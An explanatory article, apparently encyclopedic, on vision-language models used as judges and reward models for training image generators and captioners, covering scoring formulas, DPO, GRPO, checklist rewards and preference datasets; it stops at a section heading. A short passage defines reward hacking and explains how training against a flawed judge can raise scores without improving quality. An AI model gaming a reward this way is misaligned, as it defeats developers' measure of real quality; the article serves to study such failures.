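# Vision-language models as judges and reward sources in multimodal training

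## How a model's verdict becomes a training signal

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Since about 2023, researchers have used VLMs to grade the output of other models. A VLM may receive a photograph, a question and another model's answer, and rate the answer, or it may receive a prompt and the picture another model made from it, and rate the picture. Developers then use the grades to train the graded model to produce more of whatever scored well, which can improve it. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator mainly on scores from VLMs, and its Elo rating (computed from wins and losses, as in chess) rose from 1115 to 1193 in public votes between anonymous images.

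A model judge is a VLM asked to score or compare outputs, whether or not it was specially trained for the task. Pointwise judging scores one output alone, and pairwise judging picks between two. A reward model is trained specifically to give an output a number that represents human preference. A critic is an open model trained to judge, and it usually writes a reason before its verdict. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) similarly divides multimodal graders into those that generate a verdict word by word and those that output a score directly. The models that receive these scores and verdicts are the answer model, a VLM learning to write captions or answer questions about images, and the image generator, which produces an image from a text prompt.

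### Why people and programs cannot do all the grading

Having people grade a model's outputs during training is expensive and slow. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for one from a strong model. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, generated 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every training step, or 1,152 images per step and about 173,000 over 150 steps. At a dollar per image, human grading would cost about $173,000 for that run, and training would have to pause at each step until the raters finished.

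Their solution was to use human judgments once, to train a reward model. The training data was about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators, cast by users of Arena, a public site that ranks models by blind comparison. When the reward model had seen only 10,000 votes, the generator trained with it beat its own starting version in 53.7% of comparisons. With the full set of votes, the win rate was 64.2%. Both results used a VLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as the judge. With another VLM, GPT-5.4, as the judge, the win rate for the full set was 56.1%.

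Human labels also conflict with one another, and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes this about image data in particular. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while model feedback has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but a bias that every label shares does not, and training will push the model towards it.

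In mathematics and programming, software can often do the grading: a checker compares the final answer with the known one, or unit tests run the code. Even these checks are narrow, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out, because a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. For images they cover only fragments of what people care about. An object detector can establish whether the three cups in the prompt are in the picture, and optical character recognition can read back the words on a shop sign. No program can test whether a watercolour is any good. Captions pose a similar problem, since a great many different captions of one photograph can all be right. (A question with a single answer, such as the height of a bar in a chart, is the easy case.)

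The resulting score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. Wang and colleagues call a proxy misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the quality it stands for, or while harming it. This becomes more likely as training optimizes the proxy harder, because the model drifts towards outputs unlike any that the judge or reward model learned from, where a high score may no longer indicate high quality.

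### From choices to scores

Much human feedback comes as preference pairs. A preference pair is two outputs for the same input, with a label that marks the better one. Many training methods need a number for each output instead, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden strength, and that output A beats output B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes:

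P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each output a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

To train a reward model, developers usually take a language model or VLM and add a small layer that turns its internal state into one number. The network scores both outputs in a preference pair, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the network scored the preferred output two points higher, 0.69 if it scored the two equally, and 2.13 if it scored the preferred output two points lower. Ban and colleagues built their reward model this way on Qwen3.6-27B, an existing VLM, with a single pass through the votes.

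The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change its output. Because this constant can differ between prompts, a score of 0.8 "has no stable meaning" across prompts, as Li and colleagues put it. A Bradley–Terry reward model can therefore rank ten captions of one photograph, but its training does not guarantee that a caption scoring 3 on one photograph is better than a caption scoring 2 on another. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting ratings from 1 to 5 for single images and training the model to predict the rating.

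### Four uses of a score

The simplest use is to filter training data. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, a model writes perhaps 10 to 30 outputs for each prompt, a reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring outputs as they would on human-written examples. They can keep the best output for each prompt or the best outputs in the whole pool, and these rules select different data. In Lambert's worked example of five prompts with four outputs each, the top five overall include two outputs for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best output scored only 0.6. Keeping the best output for each prompt seems safer with a Bradley–Terry model, because its scores need not be comparable between prompts.

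Best-of-N selection follows the same routine but skips the fine-tuning. The model produces N outputs, and the user sees the one the scorer picks. Because the model's weights don't change, it has to generate the extra outputs for every request. Li and colleagues tried this with 16 candidates per prompt. Their scorer, after training on the captioning model's own mistakes, cut errors by 5.1 points on CHAIR, a measure of how often captions mention objects that aren't in the image.

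Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without any separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the standard goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to the starting model, with a constant β that sets the price of straying. The best model for that goal gives each output its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term is very hard to compute. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two outputs for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what is left is a loss on the model itself:

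loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). At the start the two models agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen caption and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

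In this basic form of DPO, the judge labels the pairs before training begins and isn't needed again. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) obtains its pairs by having a judge grade answers about images against a list of criteria written for each question. Li and colleagues found that one round of DPO on a captioning model's own pairs cut its CHAIR errors by 3 to 6 points, close to what best-of-16 had achieved, without generating 16 captions per request. The loss rewards only the gap between the two outputs, and Lambert observes that the probability of both often falls, with the rejected one falling further.

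The fourth use is reinforcement learning, where the model produces new outputs throughout training and a judge or reward model scores them as they come. An update should raise the probability of outputs that did better than expected, and so the method needs some idea of what to expect. Older methods train a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced, instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the group:

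advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four captions of one photograph score 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the deviations are −1, 0, 0 and +1. The squared deviations add up to 2. Dividing by four gives 0.5, and the square root of that, about 0.71, is the standard deviation. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the last caption more probable and the first less probable, while the middle two contribute nothing to the update. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) also divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation, but *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions vary. Dividing by three here would change the first and last advantages to about ±1.22.

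If all four captions score 7, every deviation is zero and so is every advantage. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing from the group, even though four captions had to be generated and judged. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues filtered the prompts before training. They had the starting model produce a group of images for each candidate prompt, scored them, and kept only prompts where the gap between the best and worst scores exceeded a threshold.

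Near-ties are a less obvious danger. GRPO divides out the size of the gaps between scores, so 7.00, 7.01, 7.01 and 7.02 produce practically the same advantages as 6, 7, 7 and 8. Random variation of a hundredth of a point in a judge's scores can therefore affect training as strongly as a real difference in quality. The formula also removes any constant added to every score for a prompt. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 still give the lowest and highest answers advantages of ±1.41, so the arbitrary per-prompt constant in a Bradley–Terry score does no harm here.

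Image generators needed an adaptation before GRPO would work on them. Many current generators refine random noise into a picture over dozens of steps, and the starting noise usually determines the rest of the path. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method, adds randomness along the path so that the generator has alternatives to learn from. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that more than 200 papers have followed it. The paper also describes a weakness of the basic version: only the finished picture receives a score, and every step gets the same credit for it, whether it settled the layout or touched up a detail.

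GRPO calls the judge far more often than the other methods. For a group of eight images, *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) counts one call if the judge sees all eight together, eight if it rates each alone, and 56 if it compares every pair in both orders. In return, the scores always apply to the model's current outputs, whereas a DPO dataset becomes outdated as the model changes. Lambert reports that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons on language models, but that developers still use it widely because it is simpler. Continually training on new scores also makes GRPO more vulnerable to reward hacking than best-of-N. Picking from 16 candidates can exploit a judge's mistake only if one of them happens to trigger it, while GRPO makes such an output more common with each update.

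### From similarity scores to checklists

In 2021 the available automatic grade was a similarity score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 followed in 2023, each trained on human choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. That year OpenAI also released GPT-4V, a general-purpose VLM that could follow grading instructions with no extra training. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared it and ten other models with human annotators. GPT-4V agreed with people on 77% of pairs, excluding ties, but its scores from 1 to 5 had a correlation of only 0.49 with theirs. Researchers then began to train judges, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces the progress from better prompts to fine-tuning and, more recently, to reinforcement learning. UnifiedReward (2025) used one VLM to score both answers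 about images and generated images. By 2026 developers were also training on checklist rewards, where the score is the share of yes/no questions about an output that a judge answers favourably. Ban and colleagues had a language model write 182,000 such questions for 10,000 prompts, about 18 for each.

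## Choosing how the judge gives its score

If a generator is given the prompt "a black dog to the left of a red bicycle" and draws both correctly but puts the dog on the right, the image meets two of the prompt's three requirements. How much the mistake lowers the score depends on the form of the score as well as on the model that produces it. GRPO is particularly sensitive to the form because it needs a score for every image and learns only from score differences between images of the same prompt.

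### Similarity between image and text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a text. OpenAI trained them on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. The training pushed each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. CLIPScore is based on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is higher when they point in more similar directions. CLIPScore was designed to grade captions, but it works equally well for grading images generated from a prompt. It takes very little compute, since a common version of CLIP has 428 million parameters, about a tenth as many as a small VLM.

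Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP treats a text as a "bag of words" and confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". This main weakness comes from its training. In a batch of unrelated captions, usually only one mentions a horse and grass, so those two words are enough to find the right match. The same words rarely appear in a different order, so the text network has little reason to record who does what to whom. The image and text networks also each reduce their input to a single vector before the two are compared, so CLIP can't compare a phrase with one part of the picture. To use invented but plausible figures, the misplaced dog might lower the similarity only from 0.32 to 0.31.

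Winoground tests for this with 400 examples. Each has two images and two captions, and the second caption only rearranges the words of the first. A scorer passes an example if each image scores higher with its own caption and each caption scores higher with its own image. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time and people pass 85.5%. CLIPScore passed 7.8% in Lin and colleagues' test. (A scorer can do worse than chance by giving one image the higher score whichever caption comes with it.)

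### A learned preference score

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 keep an encoder of this kind and retrain it on human choices. PickScore starts from a larger CLIP model and learns from about 500,000 preference pairs. Scoring still takes little compute, and the score now reflects composition and finish, which CLIPScore was not trained to assess. But the models did not learn word order from these choices. On Winoground, Lin and colleagues measured 12.8% for ImageReward, 6.8% for PickScore and 4.0% for HPSv2.

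A preference score also combines visual appeal and prompt adherence into one number, so an attractive image with the dog on the wrong side can beat a plainer one that follows the prompt. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model does not explicitly monitor prompt adherence. The two qualities do not always go together. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 commercial generators on how many of a prompt's requirements their images met. Recraft-v4 came fourth, although it ranked 29th in Arena's public votes. *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation* (2025) describes a "scoring paradox" in which scorers built on CLIP and on BLIP, a similar model, tend to give images lower scores for attractive detail that the prompt did not mention.

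Later reward models replaced the encoder with a VLM. HPSv3 uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about a million pairs, whose annotators considered both beauty and faithfulness to the prompt. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLaVA-Reward, which is built on the 4.2-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-vision. It takes its score from the VLM's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the input. The VLM processes the image before the prompt, so the prompt cannot influence how it encodes the image, and visual information fades in the deeper layers. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a small attention module that uses the final state to retrieve information from the image features as they first entered the language model. A last layer turns the result into a number. They froze the VLM's own weights and trained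 separate small sets of add-on weights for prompt alignment, visual artefacts and safety.

The module raised accuracy on safety comparisons from 81.1% to 92.1%, but accuracy on prompt alignment fell from 68.6% to 66.2%. ImageReward learned from largely the same human judgements as LLaVA-Reward. With ties excluded, LLaVA-Reward was much more accurate than ImageReward on artefacts (91.2% against 81.8%) but only slightly more accurate on alignment (66.2% against 64.7%). The 66.2% came from a variant that can only compare pairs, and the version that gives each image its own score reached 65.6%.

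LLaVA-Reward took 0.35 seconds per image because it writes no text, while EvalAlign, which writes out its reasons, took 7.01 seconds. Zhou and colleagues also used LLaVA-Reward to steer an image generator, SDXL, by repeatedly favouring the most promising of four half-finished images. This raised SDXL's score from 0.563 to 0.645 on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear with the right count, colour and position. Steering with ImageReward raised the score to 0.627, and steering with CLIPScore raised it to 0.592.

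### The probability of "yes"

A VLM can also give a score without any preference training. To generate text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. VQAScore, proposed by Lin and colleagues, puts the prompt into a question, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no", and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. The image and text pass through the same network, so the words "to the left of" can affect how the model uses the picture. With a VLM that Lin and colleagues trained for the purpose, VQAScore passed 46.0% of Winoground. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.5% for the same method with the newer Qwen3.5-27B. The method needs one pass through the model, which took about a tenth of a second per image in *DEPICT*.

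The probabilities of "yes" and "no" may not add up to one, because the model may put some weight on other tokens. If "yes" gets 0.2, "no" gets 0.6 and words such as "partly" get the remaining 0.2, normalising by dividing by the sum of 0.8 gives 0.25 for "yes" and 0.75 for "no". But normalising can hide how little probability the model put on either answer. If "yes" had 0.02 and "no" had 0.01, "yes" would get a normalised score of 0.67 even though the model had put 97% of its probability on other tokens. Ramos and colleagues don't normalise, so off-target answers lower the score.

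VQAScore's weakness is that it gives one score for the whole prompt. The misplaced dog might lower the score to 0.3 or leave it at 0.8, and in either case we couldn't tell from the score which requirement failed. Some VLMs are also biased towards answering "yes". Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 favoured "yes" on 80% of a set of questions whose correct answer was "no".

### Written ratings and pairwise choices

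The most familiar form is a written rating. It works with any VLM that returns text, and the judge can follow a detailed rubric and reason before giving a number. But the numbers are coarse, so a judge might give 7 out of 10 both to the picture with the misplaced dog and to one with a brown dog in the right place.

The token probabilities contain more information than the written number. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to ratings of 7, 8 and 9, it will normally write 7, the most likely. The expected score is:

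0.5 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 7.6

For a slightly better picture, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The judge would still write 7, but the expected score would rise to 7.7. Q-Align, an earlier scorer that Zhou and colleagues describe, computes its scores this way. The difference matters in GRPO because the generator learns nothing from a group of identical scores. In *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-32B wrote ratings for images generated from the same prompt and often gave them all the same rating.

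A pairwise judge only has to notice the difference between two candidates, such as whether the dog is on the left or the right, so it doesn't need a scale. But its verdict doesn't show how much better the winner is, and verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Comparing a large group in pairs also takes many calls. The order of presentation can affect the verdict too, so *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Showing all the candidates at once saves calls, but their order can still affect the choice. *PosterReward* (2026) reports that when judges had to pick the best of several similar images, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to choose the first one if it was good enough, and then spent most of its reasoning justifying that choice.

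### Checklists

*TIFA* (2023) split the judgement into parts. A language model writes multiple-choice questions from the prompt, each with its correct answer. A VLM then answers them from the image, and the score is the share it gets right. Later checklists mostly use yes/no questions. The dog and bicycle prompt might produce three: is there a black dog, is there a red bicycle, and is the dog to the left of the bicycle? The picture scores 2/3, and the answers show what went wrong. The similarity score had barely changed, and the 7 out of 10 could have reflected several different faults.

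The questions can depend on one another. Suppose the prompt asks for a black dog to the left of a red bicycle, but the generator draws a red car instead of the bicycle. The checklist has five questions: dog, black, bicycle, red, left. A careless judge might answer "no" only to the bicycle question and credit the car's colour and position, for a score of 4/5. Davidsonian Scene Graph, also from 2023, records which questions presuppose which others. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, a "no" to one question automatically changes the answers to all the questions that depend on it to "no". Without a bicycle, "red" and "left" also fail, and the score falls to 2/5.

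Checklists suit long prompts, such as those in *Arena-T2I Hard*, which average about 430 words and 30 questions each. Asking the questions separately would take about 30 calls per image, but Ban, Xie and colleagues found that when the judge answered the whole list in one call, 93.8% of its answers were the same and it was slightly more accurate. On the same 27B model, Ramos and colleagues measured 0.36 seconds per image for a typical checklist and 0.10 for VQAScore. Most of the checklist's time is spent writing the questions, but in GRPO all the images in a group share a prompt, so one set of questions serves the whole group.

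A short checklist often produces ties because it has few possible scores (only four for three yes-or-no questions). Replacing each answer with the probability of a yes makes the score continuous. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) does this and combines the items by geometric mean, so a single failure lowers the score more than it would with an ordinary average. For example, items at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

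The method depends on good questions. Lin and colleagues found that, for a prompt about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily, Davidsonian Scene Graph produced the question "is the someone happy?", which has no clear answer. Checklists can also miss additions the prompt didn't request, so Ban and colleagues score those separately.

Negation causes a subtler failure in checklists, many of which assume that a good image earns a "yes" to every question. If the prompt is "a clown without a balloon", the checklist may ask "Is there a balloon?", and a faithful image then loses points because the correct answer is "no". Ramos and colleagues tested this with photographs that each had four candidate captions, many of them containing negations. A checklist that used probabilities but assumed the correct answer was always "yes" chose the right caption 19% of the time, below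 the 25% expected from guessing.

Their remedy, DEPICT, has the VLM answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone, and scores how far the answers agree:

agreement = P(yes from image) × P(yes from caption) + P(no from image) × P(no from caption)

If the probability of "no" is 0.9 given the image and 0.95 given the caption, the agreement is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86. The old rule would have given this faithful image 0.1. DEPICT also gives less weight to questions that the caption leaves open. With the new rule, accuracy on the caption test rose to 88%. VQAScore reached 85% and needed no such fix, because its single question includes the word "without". The full method averages the checklist score with VQAScore because the two tend to fail on different images.

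### Recovering the prompt from the image

The newest form measures how likely a VLM is to produce the prompt after seeing the image, without asking the judge a question. CogView used this idea in 2021 to rerank its own images, and *PromptEcho* used it as a training reward in April 2026. In July, *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpectraReward and tested it with a wide range of judges.

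The VLM receives the image and then the prompt, one token after another. At each position it has a probability for the token that actually comes next. SpectraReward averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

reward = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ log P(next prompt token | earlier prompt tokens, image)

Here T is the number of tokens in the prompt, and the sum covers every token after the first. The VLM generates no text, so it needs only one pass. Suppose the word "left" has a probability of 0.6 when the dog is on the left and 0.15 when it is on the right, and the other words are unaffected. The logarithms differ by 1.39, so averaged over ten scored tokens, the misplaced dog lowers the reward by 0.14. In Huang and colleagues' example, an image with five cats instead of two mainly lowered the probability of "Two".

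Some words are easier to predict than others whatever the picture shows, but this difference cancels within a group, like the per-prompt constant in a Bradley–Terry score. In a long prompt, one wrong word could have little effect on the average. Huang and colleagues tried rescaling each word's score before averaging. The best version brought a small gain on long prompts, but there were losses elsewhere, and they kept the plain average.

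The paper's main experiment used advantage weighted matching, a method related to GRPO, to train BAGEL, a model that both understands and generates images. Training ran for 380 steps on 512 images each, or about 195,000 images in all. The paper also tests a self-scoring variant, Self-SpectraReward, in which BAGEL's understanding half scores the images from its generating half. The table shows how BAGEL did on GenEval and TIIF-Bench after training with each judge. TIIF-Bench tests instruction following with short and long versions of its prompts.

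| Judge | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BAGEL before training) | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Gemma3-12B, pretrained only | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
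| BAGEL itself | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Almost every judge helped, but bigger ones did not reliably help more. In the Qwen family, results improved slightly from 8B to 30B, then fell at 235B to below those of the 8B judge. Parameter counts are a rough guide here, since the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token and the 235B model about 22 billion. Huang and colleagues suspect that the ability to describe a picture, the basic skill the reward relies on, stops improving at a moderate model size. The Gemma result fits this, since the version without instruction training matched or beat the one with it.

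*PromptEcho* found that its 32B judge produced a better generator than its 8B judge on most tests, with GenEval scores of 0.82 and 0.77 respectively. This doesn't contradict a decline at 235B, a size it didn't test. Part of the gap may simply be because the 32B model wrote the training prompts, so it was scoring text in its own style.

Huang and colleagues attribute BAGEL's success as its own judge to a shared vision encoder and training history, which would make the judging half well suited to the images that the generating half produces. One of their checks supports this explanation. Self-SpectraReward normally also receives image features from the encoder that BAGEL uses for generation, and without them its GenEval score fell to 87.8, the same as with Qwen3-VL-8B. The pattern also held for OmniGen2, whose average over four tests rose from 79.7 to 83.7 with the 30B judge and to 84.9 with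 its own 3B understanding half.

The form of the score mattered more than the choice of judge. BAGEL scored 84.0 on GenEval before this training. Training on a written rating from 1 to 5 lowered that to 77.7, and training on the probability of "yes" lowered it to 83.1. Training on prompt likelihood, in the self-scoring version, raised it to 89.5. An earlier checklist reward had raised BAGEL's score only to 85.0, but with a different training algorithm. When Huang and colleagues trained on that checklist with their own algorithm, BAGEL reached 88.0, which reduces prompt likelihood's lead over checklists from 4.5 points to 1.5.

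SpectraReward also improved three other generators. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Huang and colleagues compared it with training directly on the GenEval score. Direct training scored higher on GenEval itself, 92.8 against SpectraReward's 85.7, but lower on every other test, including long TIIF prompts, 75.3 against 84.6.

SpectraReward covers only what the prompt spells out. A prompt for hot coffee implies steam, but a picture without steam may score almost as high as one with it, because the word "steam" isn't in the prompt and so can't become less likely. SpectraReward also doesn't directly measure beauty or safety, and Huang and colleagues suggest combining it with other reward models for those.

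## Building open preference data from a proprietary judge

Training a reward model or using DPO requires preference pairs, usually tens of thousands or more. Few developers of open models have a source of human votes like Arena's, so since 2023 many have paid for a proprietary VLM's judgments and published the results. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) was the first large dataset of this kind for answers about images. It has 82,400 prompts about 67,000 images, and GPT-4V's ratings yield 399,400 preference pairs.

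### From prompts to labelled pairs

Li, Xie and colleagues first gathered prompts and images from existing collections of conversations, documents, medical images and academic tasks, and added red-teaming prompts, which try to provoke harmful answers. Removing duplicates takes care, because "How many people are there?" is a different question for every photograph. For a later dataset, described in *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) grouped 10 million examples by image instead of wording and sampled about 30,000 across the groups.

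For each prompt, VLFeedback collects answers from at least four models chosen at random from a pool of 12, which ranges from small open models to GPT-4V itself. Four answers make six pairs, so 82,400 prompts could give about 494,000 pairs. The dataset has fewer, probably mostly because of ties.

The judge uses the rubric to rate each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. The wording is loose enough that an answer with one wrong colour could get a 2 or a 3 for faithfulness, since a 2 means "some inaccuracies or minor deviations" and a 3 allows "subtle inaccuracies". The three ratings are averaged, so a high helpfulness rating can offset an invented detail. An answer rated 5, 3 and 5 averages 4.33, which is higher than the 4.0 for a more accurate but less helpful answer rated 3, 4 and 5.

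A careful builder queries the judge at least twice, with the answers in a different order each time. Li, Xie and colleagues saved money by putting all four answers and all three aspects into one call, and they report no second call. By their count, this cost $0.004 per prompt, or about $330 for the whole dataset, compared with $0.50 per sample for an earlier human-labelled set. But any position bias in GPT-4V's judgments stayed in the labels. Newer judges still have this bias. In *PosterReward*, GPT-5 picked the better of two recent posters 90% of the time when that poster came first and 76% when it came second.

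Preference datasets also need a rule for ties. VLFeedback drops tied pairs, which is simple but removes the closest comparisons. *EditScore* (2025) introduced EditReward-Bench, a benchmark for judges of edited images, for which experts sorted images into tiers. If one image is best, three are tied and one is worst, seven of the ten possible pairs remain usable. Zhang and colleagues' annotators resolve ties by hand, writing a correct answer when all the candidates are poor and adding errors to one when all are good.

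The next step is filtering, which discarded most of the candidate pairs in *PosterReward*. For film posters, a cheap model ranked each group of images six times, and only pairs ranked in the same order at least five times were kept. Random rankings would pass about 22% of pairs, so this test is weaker than it sounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V then compared each remaining pair, with the images shown in both orders. Across all types of poster, this panel judged about 308,000 candidate pairs, giving some 1.8 million verdicts, and the final dataset has 70,000 pairs.

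The last step is to audit a sample by hand. On 200 comparisons from VLFeedback, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. On 200 red-teaming comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported 83.1% agreement between GPT-4V and people on 100 comparisons. These samples are too small to distinguish 76% from 83.1%, since even with 200 comparisons the margin of error is about six points either way.

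### What Silkie gained

Li, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open 7B model, on these pairs with DPO and called the result Silkie. Training raised the model's perception score on MME, a broad test of VLMs, from 1439 to 1540 and its cognition score from 363 to 397. Its score on MM-Vet, which tests combinations of skills, rose from 45.7 to 49.9. With only a fifth of the data, the MM-Vet score was 45.1, no better than before training.

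Li, Xie and colleagues also tested two simpler rules that need no judge. Always preferring the longest answer lowered the MME perception score to 1334, and always preferring GPT-4V's answer lowered it to 1210, partly because the model began to write detailed answers where the test required short ones. The judge's ratings therefore captured more than an answer's length or which model wrote it. Plain fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers did better than either rule, raising the perception score to 1583, above Silkie's, but it hurt performance on two tests of multimodal reasoning that Silkie improved on.

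Another group's measurements support the gain in accuracy. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 40.4% of Qwen-VL-Chat's detailed image descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there, compared with 27.1% of Silkie's. Training on the full dataset hardly changed safety, because it contained too few red-teaming pairs. A separate DPO run on those pairs alone raised the average safety score from 5.71 to 7.19.

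### The same method for generated images

VisionPrefer applies the method to image generation. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, started with prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection. GPT-4V rewrote prompts to remove some of the stylistic clutter, such as the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski, which appears in 15% of DiffusionDB prompts. Various generators then made four images per prompt, and GPT-4V rated each for prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity (for example, whether hands and objects have the right shape) and harmlessness. The ratings yielded 1.2 million preference choices. The paper gives both 179,000 and 613,000 as the number of prompts, but only the smaller figure fits its total of about 760,000 images.

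Before relying on GPT-4V, Wu and colleagues tested it on two sets of human choices. Its accuracy was around 70%, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time on one set and 78% on the other. Gemini Pro Vision and the open LLaVA 1.6-34B did worse. Comparing GPT-4V's ratings of the images also matched human choices better than asking it to rank them directly.

VP-Score, a reward model trained on VisionPrefer, averaged 70.5% across three tests of human preference. HPSv2, which learned from human choices, averaged 71.3%, and PickScore averaged 70.4%. That is a good result for a dataset with no human labels. The evidence from training generators is weaker. In human comparisons, the generator trained with VP-Score won or tied more than half the time against every rival, but two identical generators would also do this because ties count. The harmlessness ratings had a clearer effect. On unsafe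 prompts, an automatic filter flagged 4.4% of the VP-Score generator's images for sexual content, compared with 21.1% after training with HPSv2.

### Splitting answers into checkable claims

RLAIF-V avoids the proprietary judge by giving an open one an easier task. A language model splits an answer into separate factual claims, such as "the clock reads around 11:20", and leaves out opinions. Each claim becomes a yes/no question, and an open VLM, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, estimates the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more likely than "yes", so an answer with fewer such claims is preferred.

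Yu and colleagues also changed the source of the answers, sampling both answers in each pair from the model in training, with the same prompt and different random seeds. The two answers then share a style, so the main difference left to learn is accuracy. When they replaced the preferred answers with human-written ones, which were presumably more accurate, the trained model hallucinated objects in 25.7% of its descriptions instead of 10.1%.

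Researchers compared labelling methods by training LLaVA 1.5 7B on equal amounts of data from each. Before this training, 54.5% of the model's descriptions contained a hallucinated object.

| Source of the labels | Pairs people accepted | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, one overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
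| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |

The 34B judge was almost useless at rating whole answers but the best of the four at checking single claims. The acceptance rates look high next to VLFeedback's own 76% because Yu and colleagues counted a pair as correct if people thought the preferred answer was at least as good as the other, which includes ties. But claim-splitting counts errors and ignores omissions, so a vague answer can beat a useful one that contains a single error. Yu and colleagues partly guard against this by discarding pairs until preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length.

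### Paying people instead

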